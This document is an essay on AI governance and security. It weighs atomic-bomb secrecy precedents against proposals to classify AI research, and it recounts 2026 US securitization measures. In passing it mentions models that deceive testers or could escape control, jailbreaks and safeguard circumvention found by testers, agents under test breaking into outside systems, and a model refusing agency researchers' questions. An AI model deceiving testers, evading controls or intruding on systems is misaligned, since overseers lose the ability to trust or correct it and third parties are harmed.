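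## What nuclear-style secrecy would do to AI safety work

Outbreak reporting depends on people who find a danger telling others. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb kept most of their findings secret, and Aschenbrenner's proposal to treat AI weights and research findings as state secrets follows their example. Secrecy might keep a dangerous model from criminals and rival governments, but it might also keep information from the people who test models and prepare for what they can do.

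### How atomic secrecy grew

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1936 he gave his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The idea became much easier to think of in January 1939, when news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, became public. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only Szilárd and a Soviet physicist had reached the idea in the previous six years, but three more people did so independently within about a week of the news.

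Szilárd asked the others to keep quiet. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's decision when he met Szilárd and another physicist, Edward Teller, in March 1939. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and his team's articles that spring showed that a chain reaction was possible. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes the physicists' self-censorship as fairly complete only a year or more later. By then Szilárd had also persuaded a colleague to delay a paper containing the idea behind the plutonium bomb. Researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and wrote to a journal about it, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*.

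General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, turned this voluntary habit into a system by dividing the work into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own job required. After the war, Congress put the secrecy into law through the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" category, Restricted Data. *Restricted Data*, the US Department of Energy's definition, covers the use of fissile material to produce energy as well as bombs. The rule applies even to what a private citizen works out at home.

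American courts have tested this rule once. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, The Progressive, to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied largely on public sources. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

### How much time secrecy bought

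Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, investigated Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. Szilárd got scientists to withhold many sensitive results, but Joliot-Curie's publication prompted several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project. This may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind the United States for other reasons.

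It is hard to judge what a secret achieved, as the wartime history of graphite shows. Early reactors needed a material to slow neutrons down, and graphite can do this if it contains very little boron. Fermi kept his results on graphite secret, which Ord thinks probably left Germany dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany gave up graphite for good reason. The impurities in its best graphite absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the purest American grade. American petroleum coke, the raw material for purer graphite, had stopped reaching Germany in January 1940. Publishing Fermi's results might have encouraged German scientists to look for purer graphite, but it wouldn't have given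 them any.

American secrecy about the atomic bomb failed against the Soviet Union. In 1944 the head of the Soviet atomic programme noted that his latest batch of intelligence ran to about 3,000 pages. Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the four-year American monopoly to five or six.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He suspects that secrets would be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers in the West, and that no other country's spies did nearly as well.

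The Soviets also learned from the secrecy itself. In 1940 they noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing in American journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. In August 1945 Groves released an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, partly to show scientists exactly what they could discuss. Its first printing included a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors. The second printing omitted it, and Soviet readers who compared the two realized the sentence was important.

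### What secrecy cost the people who kept it

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that secrecy damaged the US government's own decisions about atomic weapons after 1945. Groves predicted a long American monopoly, partly because he was trying to buy up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. He treated that effort as a state secret, so other people couldn't check his reasoning. Szilárd and two senior science officials thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore to build a bomb fairly quickly, but compartmentalization rules prevented them from making their case, and President Truman believed Groves.

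Secrecy also hampered military planners. In January 1946 they drew up a plan that required 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven.

After news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946, public support for international control of atomic energy fell, and officials with access to secrets gained influence because nobody else could judge how serious the threat was. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can also help cooperation, because leaders can sometimes make peace offers in private that voters would punish. They cite the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians.

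Secrecy also weakened a safety check. In the summer of 1942 Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was impossible. Ord praises them for taking the idea seriously, but points out that nobody outside the project could review their work, and that the scientists wanted the bomb for their country. They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 American scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tonnes of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

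An AI company that decides privately whether its model could escape human control is in a similar position. Ord suggests that even a secret project could have had a second team repeat the analysis independently and a "red team" argue against going ahead.

### Five kinds of AI secret

If Congress applied the atomic rule to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all information about them would be secret from the moment it existed. A researcher who found that such a model deceived its testers would break the law by warning a colleague at another company. The rule would treat a model's weights and a warning about the model alike, although different people gain and lose from hiding each.

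| What someone keeps secret | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and anyone whom a thief could harm with a copy | Researchers and small companies that want to study or adapt the model |
| Training methods | The developer and its government, until rivals find the same method | Regulators who need to know how many chips a dangerous model takes |
| Dangerous capabilities | People whom an attacker could harm after learning what to try | Defenders who could have prepared |
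| Test results | A developer whose model did badly | Customers, regulators and other developers |
| Incidents | The developer, and its users while engineers fix the fault | Victims, and laboratories that could make the same mistake |

Keeping a model's weights secret interferes less with safety work than other kinds of secrecy do. Outsiders can still test the model through its developer's servers, although some research into how models work requires the weights.

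Training methods are much harder to protect. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model and published its training method. Knowing that something works makes it worth spending money to try, as when the Soviet government expanded its atomic programme right after Hiroshima.

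Even so, a short delay could help governments that control chips. If secrecy slowed the efficiency gains available to outsiders from threefold to 1.8-fold a year, chip inspectors could keep track of a given capability for nearly twice as long. Nobody has shown that secrecy could slow progress that much, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies that publish their methods.

Biologists have already argued over whether to publish dangerous findings, a question that dangerous AI capabilities also raise. In 2011, after teams in the Netherlands and the United States created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details. Scientists who favoured full publication said that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Their opponents said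 that few countries monitored bird viruses closely enough to benefit, and that an attacker needed only one copy of the paper. The board wanted officials to share the details with scientists who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. It reversed its position in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

The Microsoft-led group that found the gap in DNA screening in 2025 handled sensitive information better. It published the finding but gave the sensitive data to a non-profit that vets people who ask for it. AI testers could similarly publish how much a model helps with a biological weapon and show the actual questions and answers only to vetted specialists. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is more secretive because it relies on a classified threshold.

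The timing of disclosure matters more for AI than it did for bird flu. Publishing what a model can do also shows its users what to ask for, so the developer needs a chance to restrict the model first. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict it once it is released, so a warning may help attackers and defenders equally.

Someone also has to decide whether a finding is published. Ord describes the "unilateralist's curse," in which any one person can publish, so the person most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. Fermi avoided this by accepting a vote, but Joliot-Curie did not. A vote works only among people who know about one another's findings, so laboratories have to share some of their findings with each other before secrecy begins.

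The case for secrecy is weakest for test results and incidents. Developers could train a model on the questions in a safety test, so those should stay hidden, but there are few good reasons to hide the score from a regulator. A company may need to keep a security flaw secret for some days while it fixes it. A government can also receive this information without making it public, as California does with its confidential incident reports.

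### Theft from AI companies

The best argument for secrecy concerns model weights. A spy who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer therefore wanted international control to rest on something other than secrecy, and Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein explaining that no amount of knowledge could make a bomb without raw uranium. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Controlling a finished AI model therefore depends more on secrecy than controlling the bomb did, and the developer can't undo a single breach.

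In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets. According to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, prosecutors allege that he moved more than 500 files about Google's AI infrastructure to his personal accounts over a year, and that he got past Google's security software by pasting the information into a notes program and converting it to PDFs.

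On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. He is charged with intercepting private conversations or trying to, and is presumed innocent. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* reports that it was unclear whether he had acted alone, for another company or for a state.

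If the allegations are true, both men were insiders with staff passes. Government-style vetting might catch some people like this, but Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging atomic spies, worked inside Los Alamos. Simpler measures, such as security cameras, would help too. The OpenAI conference room had no camera until after the company found the device.

None of these measures requires a company to hide its safety findings, but fear of spies can lead companies to do so. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the arrest of an OpenAI employee underscored the importance of winning the race to develop AI, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*. A whistleblower had already suggested, without evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

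Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances and worry about whether employees will still be able to discuss safety, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the information. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, researchers in such a dispute could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

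### Britain loses its early access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and reports weaknesses to their developers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 the institute had found ways around the protections of every system it had tested. But over several generations of models, the time its staff needed to find a method that worked for almost any request had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute can do this testing only if companies give it access.

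In September 2026 they stopped doing so consistently. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its first release without early access for the institute. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received it. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models, and Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share them abroad until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies" and reports the official's claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim seems hard to reconcile with the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI allowed before releasing the model that same month.

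LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the Mythos refusal to the White House request as well. This is uncertain because the refusal came three weeks before the request became public, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed course (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. The block had lasted less than three weeks after it became public, or about six weeks in total if it also explains the Mythos refusal. The harm was a loss of independent checking, since nobody has identified a danger that the institute would have caught in that time.

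Atomic history partly supports the White House. Fuchs reached Los Alamos as part of the British delegation, so sharing with Britain gave the Soviet Union one of its best sources. But British scientists had also pointed out a basic error that the Americans had overlooked for two years in their plans for a uranium bomb. Ord thinks the United States probably couldn't have built the bomb during the war without British help.

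Sharing a model for testing should carry less risk than sharing a bomb design, because testers can query the model on the developer's servers without receiving its weights. The remaining risk is that they learn which dangerous requests the model will answer, and the institute could protect that information as a government laboratory protects other secrets. Asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

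## Who decides when AI becomes a national security matter

Britain lost its early access to American models because of a request from the White House's cyber office. Congress had not voted on it, and no regulator had published a rule. A small group of American officials has controlled nuclear secrets since the 1940s, and some critics worry that a similar group is starting to control decisions about AI. Political scientists call this kind of shift "securitization".

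### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how an issue becomes a security matter. Governments deal with most problems through ordinary politics, in which opponents can object, officials publish their reasons and courts can overturn decisions. An issue can leave ordinary politics when someone with authority, usually a political leader, claims that it threatens the survival of the state or of something else people value. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can take exceptional measures that it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or limits on rights. The audience may be the public, a parliament or the officials who must carry out the policy.

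The three scholars call the claim alone a "securitizing move", because the audience may not believe it. For them, an issue can count as securitized even if the government never uses exceptional powers, as long as the audience would tolerate them. Tolerance is hard to observe, so measures officials have taken are better evidence.

Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real. The sea is a real danger to the Netherlands, and the Dutch treat their dikes as urgent without anyone having to argue the case each time. Securitization changes who decides and how much they have to explain. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally regard it as a failure of ordinary politics, though they accept that it is sometimes unavoidable.

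Good evidence that AI has become a national security matter would be officials describing a threat to national survival, courts or legislators deferring to them for that reason, and officials acting without published criteria or a real chance of appeal. A security agency's involvement is not enough, since armies also buy ordinary products such as boots.

### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other American companies AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

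According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers. Congress passed one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018 after worries about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei.

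Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A federal judge in California blocked the first designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, along with Hegseth's instruction to contractors. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

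On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable. Where the law was ambiguous, they read it in the government's favour because of the national security concerns. The evidence they relied on included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

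The evidence in the record was weaker than that fear suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

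The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Washington judges held that the 2018 law didn't require a bad motive, and they did not dispute that Anthropic lacked one. The dissenting judge thought the law did require one. Together the rulings removed the most unusual measure, the ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to remove Claude from its own systems and supply chain.

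Even so, the Washington ruling is the clearest case in 2026 of an audience accepting a security claim. The judges gave the government the benefit of the doubt because it had invoked national security. Seventeen former senior officials from administrations of both parties asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the law requires officials to identify a specific threat and consider alternatives before acting. Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, which they called "the hallmark of pretext". They also pointed out that the Pentagon still wanted Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding software flaws.

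*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump took the government's side, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI. Companies that describe their products as a danger to the world have little basis to object when a government agrees, but an AI that helps terrorists poses a different danger from one that refuses an order.

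On 18 November the administration asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to rehear it anyway, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

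### The June order

The administration had started from the opposite position. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recalls that Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and that the White House's plan that July treated AI as a race the United States would win by removing regulation. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a preview of Mythos to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

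Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process with the following steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects classified networks, and CISA helps civilian agencies and industries defend theirs.
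2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also gives developers no rights that they could enforce in court, so a company that takes part cannot appeal against the threshold, which it may never see.

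The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the process does not settle what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the 30 days end. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Trump dropped that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and media reports credited David Sacks, his former AI adviser, with persuading him to delay the order.

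### The memorandum to security agencies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is dated 5 June in the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum covers the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence.

In a memorandum, Trump told security agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable or change an AI system that the military depends on. The agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Klare reads the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

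The memorandum also forbids security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic had wanted, since lawful surveillance can still cover millions of people. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, calls the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights lip service.

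The contract rule is weak evidence of securitization, because a buyer who rejects a supplier over its terms is doing nothing exceptional. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which is stronger evidence because outsiders cannot tell whether the annex changes the published policy.

### The directive that switched off two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company, citing technologies essential to national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes his instruction to suspend access for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials and the company disagreed about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and how far adversaries could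 exploit it. Anthropic responded to the instruction by switching off both models for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days.

The Commerce Department restricted two models seven weeks before the deadline for the process meant to assess them. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently tipped off the department. Under the order of 2 June, Commerce had only a consulting role in the new tests, which were not due until August.

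Commerce had previously applied export controls mostly to chips and chipmaking equipment. The directive extended them to a model itself, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in government. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the public consultation and court review that apply to ordinary regulations, so Anthropic had fewer ways to challenge the directive than to challenge the Pentagon's label.

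The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a group of technology and security executives had asked Lutnick to do so and to handle future risk assessments openly. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who considered the process behind the reversal opaque as well.

This export order is the 2026 measure closest to the exceptional kind described in the theory. It took effect at once, without published criteria, and ended before any court had ruled. The evidence of acceptance is weaker, because Anthropic's compliance does not necessarily mean it agreed that its product threatened the nation.

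### The intelligence chief's task force

On 4 October, Trump put a task force he calls the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton. According to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, the appointment means that the head of the intelligence agencies will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

Its membership is more mixed than its leadership. Hindustan Times names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. Vice-President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

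The reported charter covers banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and water. The members have 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Trump promised to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

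The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating criminal and civil cases, including those against foreign states that misuse American AI. The FBI and the department's National Security Division belong to it, as do the divisions that handle competition, civil cases, ordinary crime and fraud, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

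This task force absorbed one that the department had created in January, on Trump's orders, to challenge state AI laws in court. The same prosecutors' office will therefore both pursue foreign misuse of AI and oversee lawsuits against states' civilian AI rules.

### The critics' case

In RUSI's commentary, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials. But she objects that a few people are deciding who may use the models, and on what terms, without disclosing their criteria. She expects three kinds of damage.

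Each AI company has its own scheme for giving cyber defenders early or less restricted access to its models, and governments are now adding theirs. Outside testers have no agreed definition of sufficient access. A researcher whom one company trusts may get no access from another and cannot find out why. Hurel asks whether a safety review needs 30 days of government access, or whether that was simply the number officials and companies could agree on. Brennan's account of the 90-day draft suggests that bargaining had a lot to do with the final number.

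Another is exclusion. The June directive showed American allies that they could lose a model overnight. Hurel expects more governments to pay for their own models, as a group of British companies including BAE Systems plans to do, or to build on open-weight models from China. Singapore's national programme already uses Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, the restrictions could weaken American influence over how other countries use AI, though governments had reasons to want their own models before June.

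She is most concerned about capture, meaning that the government will shape companies' products and policies through private pressure. Companies benefit commercially from being trusted government partners, and each negotiates alone. Anthropic, newly designated a supply chain risk, was in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" preview. A published standard for access would give companies something to cite when officials asked for more.

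Events in September gave this argument some support. The cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models abroad, and neither is known to have refused, although the June order did not require them to comply. Anthropic's lawsuits are evidence against the argument, because the company sued the government while under heavy pressure and won one of the two cases.

Hurel also thinks officials watch the wrong things. The danger from a model depends partly on the tools and skill of the people using it. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Better passwords and patches would protect against such attacks whichever model the attackers used.

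The Brennan Center has a different and partly opposing complaint. It doubts that the agencies can do the job. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, it has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office, and the White House proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knows banks, but the Brennan Center thinks it lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks across government.

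The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent authority that could test advanced models and perhaps license them. That would give the state more power over AI companies than the June order does. The Center objects to control that is unaccountable and poorly staffed, so someone who shares its objection could accept strict control under a public law.

In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Elif Davutoğlu, a policy researcher at TED University in Ankara, argues that the United States has turned frontier AI into a strategic asset without nationalising any company. Because people use the same models at school and at work, she fears that security priorities set in secret could shape civilian life before the public can debate them.

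### The defenders' case

Supporters of the security agencies can point first to the attacks. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the June order by noting that models can find unknown software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. Agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. The July incidents are evidence against the claim that the June order responded to an invented emergency.

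They can also claim that the security agencies have the expertise. Horizon credits the NSA with one of the government's deepest pools of technical talent in cyber security. Its staff already protect classified networks and know which attacks would matter most. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, as it does for other safety tests. Hurel concedes some of this when she writes that governments could standardise their methods even where the details stay classified.

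The NSA is not a neutral judge, though. It spies on foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and its director also leads the military's Cyber Command, so it has a use for the software flaws that a powerful model finds. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool that the agency had developed and kept secret. The WannaCry attackers used it, forcing British hospitals to turn patients away. An agency that both spies and defends might want to keep a strong model for itself and its partners.

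The defenders' remaining argument is that the president used the powers he had because nobody else was acting. Congress had indeed passed no law on frontier AI, but the administration itself had dismantled the previous president's rules in 2025. It also had a civilian evaluator available, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which has voluntary agreements with the main developers and a mandate to test models for cyber and biological dangers. Horizon notes that the June order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, and that OpenAI and others in the industry have publicly argued that a civilian body should run the evaluations.

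### How much has changed hands

Comparing the main measures by who decides, and whether anyone can check the decision, gives a mixed picture.

| Measure | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain label | Defence secretary | Yes, in law, but courts disagree about what they require | Company, in court |
| "Covered frontier model" | NSA director | No | Nobody, but companies need not take part |
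| Export directive | Commerce secretary | No | Company, with very limited court review |
| EU model evaluations | European Commission's AI Office | Yes, in the AI Act | Company, in the EU's courts |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature; the attorney general enforces it | Yes | Company, in court |

The European and Californian laws are strong evidence against any claim that AI as a whole has become a security matter. Legislators debated them in public, and anyone can read the thresholds. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Hurel cites these powers to show that governments can inspect models without secrecy. But she notes that companies are reluctant to give access to a regulator that can punish them.

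These state and EU laws apply to the same companies as the federal measures, so frontier AI now has two systems of oversight. The Justice Department's campaign against the state laws makes them vulnerable. The EU laws are safer, but they could not have kept Fable 5 running in Paris in June.

The task force is weaker counter-evidence. Two of its three vice-chairs run civilian agencies, and it mostly covers ordinary regulatory subjects. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited the risk rules of that agency and of the Federal Reserve as models. But the task force can only make recommendations, and it reports to the president who appointed its chair. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A final report that proposes legislation would be a move back towards ordinary politics, while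 one that proposes more executive orders with classified parts would strengthen the critics' case.

Officials have seldom made the claim that the theory requires, which is that AI threatens survival. The June order refers only to "new national security considerations". Scientists and company heads used stronger language in 2023, when they compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On the evidence so far, the administration has intermittently securitized access to the models best at cyberattacks. The rest of AI policy is still open to debate in legislatures and courts.

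### Did the nuclear comparison cause the shift?

The timing suggests that the comparison did not cause the administration's change in policy. The comparison became popular in 2023, but the administration spent 2025 removing rules. Its policy changed within about two months of the Mythos preview in April 2026. Klare attributes the change to models that slipped past their safeguards, the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the discovery that Mythos could help hackers.

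Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions nuclear weapons or cites nuclear policy as a precedent. Officials used laws that came from other disputes, mainly over foreign suppliers and the export of sensitive technology. An order based on the "born secret" rule for atomic information would have been much harsher. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, has no task under the order and shares its tasks under the memorandum with other agencies.

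This evidence is incomplete because officials may have had nuclear precedents in mind without writing them down, and the annex is secret. Years of talk about an AI bomb or an AI Manhattan Project may also have made judges and voters more willing to accept that AI belongs with the security agencies, though nobody has measured such an effect. The weapons laboratories could also gain a larger role for practical reasons, since they have classified facilities and scientists who understand nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Horizon considers them a plausible home for model testing if CAISI loses that work.

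If the comparison mostly accompanied the shift rather than causing it, persuading people to drop it would change little. Returning these decisions to ordinary politics would require amending the procurement and export laws or passing a law that gave a civilian agency the job. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November. They will probably investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They could hold hearings on the June directive without Trump's agreement, but he could veto any law that took the decision away from him.

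## The Manhattan Project as a model for building advanced AI

The security measures of 2026 gave officials more say over who may use frontier models, but private companies still build the models. Some Americans want the government to direct or pay for that work as well, and they cite the Manhattan Project as proof that it can.

### The wartime project

Work on the atomic bomb started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Leó Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be developing one. Roosevelt set up a committee, but by the spring of 1940 it had allocated only $6,000, to buy graphite for experiments, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*. Work sped up when General Groves took charge in September 1942, and the project tested a bomb less than three years later, in July 1945, according to Windows on Theory's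 *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023).

The project made one product, the atomic bomb, for one customer, the US Army. A test explosion in the New Mexico desert showed that the plutonium design worked. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of the money went to factories that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The government owned the factories, but companies such as DuPont built and ran them under contract.

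The German programme was far behind. In 1942 German officials decided against a large bomb programme because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. American scientists could not know this, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that they were right to call for a sprint to build one, given the limited information they had. But it also says that no other state had a serious bomb programme during the war, and that the sprint created secrets for the Soviet Union to steal.

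By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured documents showing how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### What the two American texts ask for

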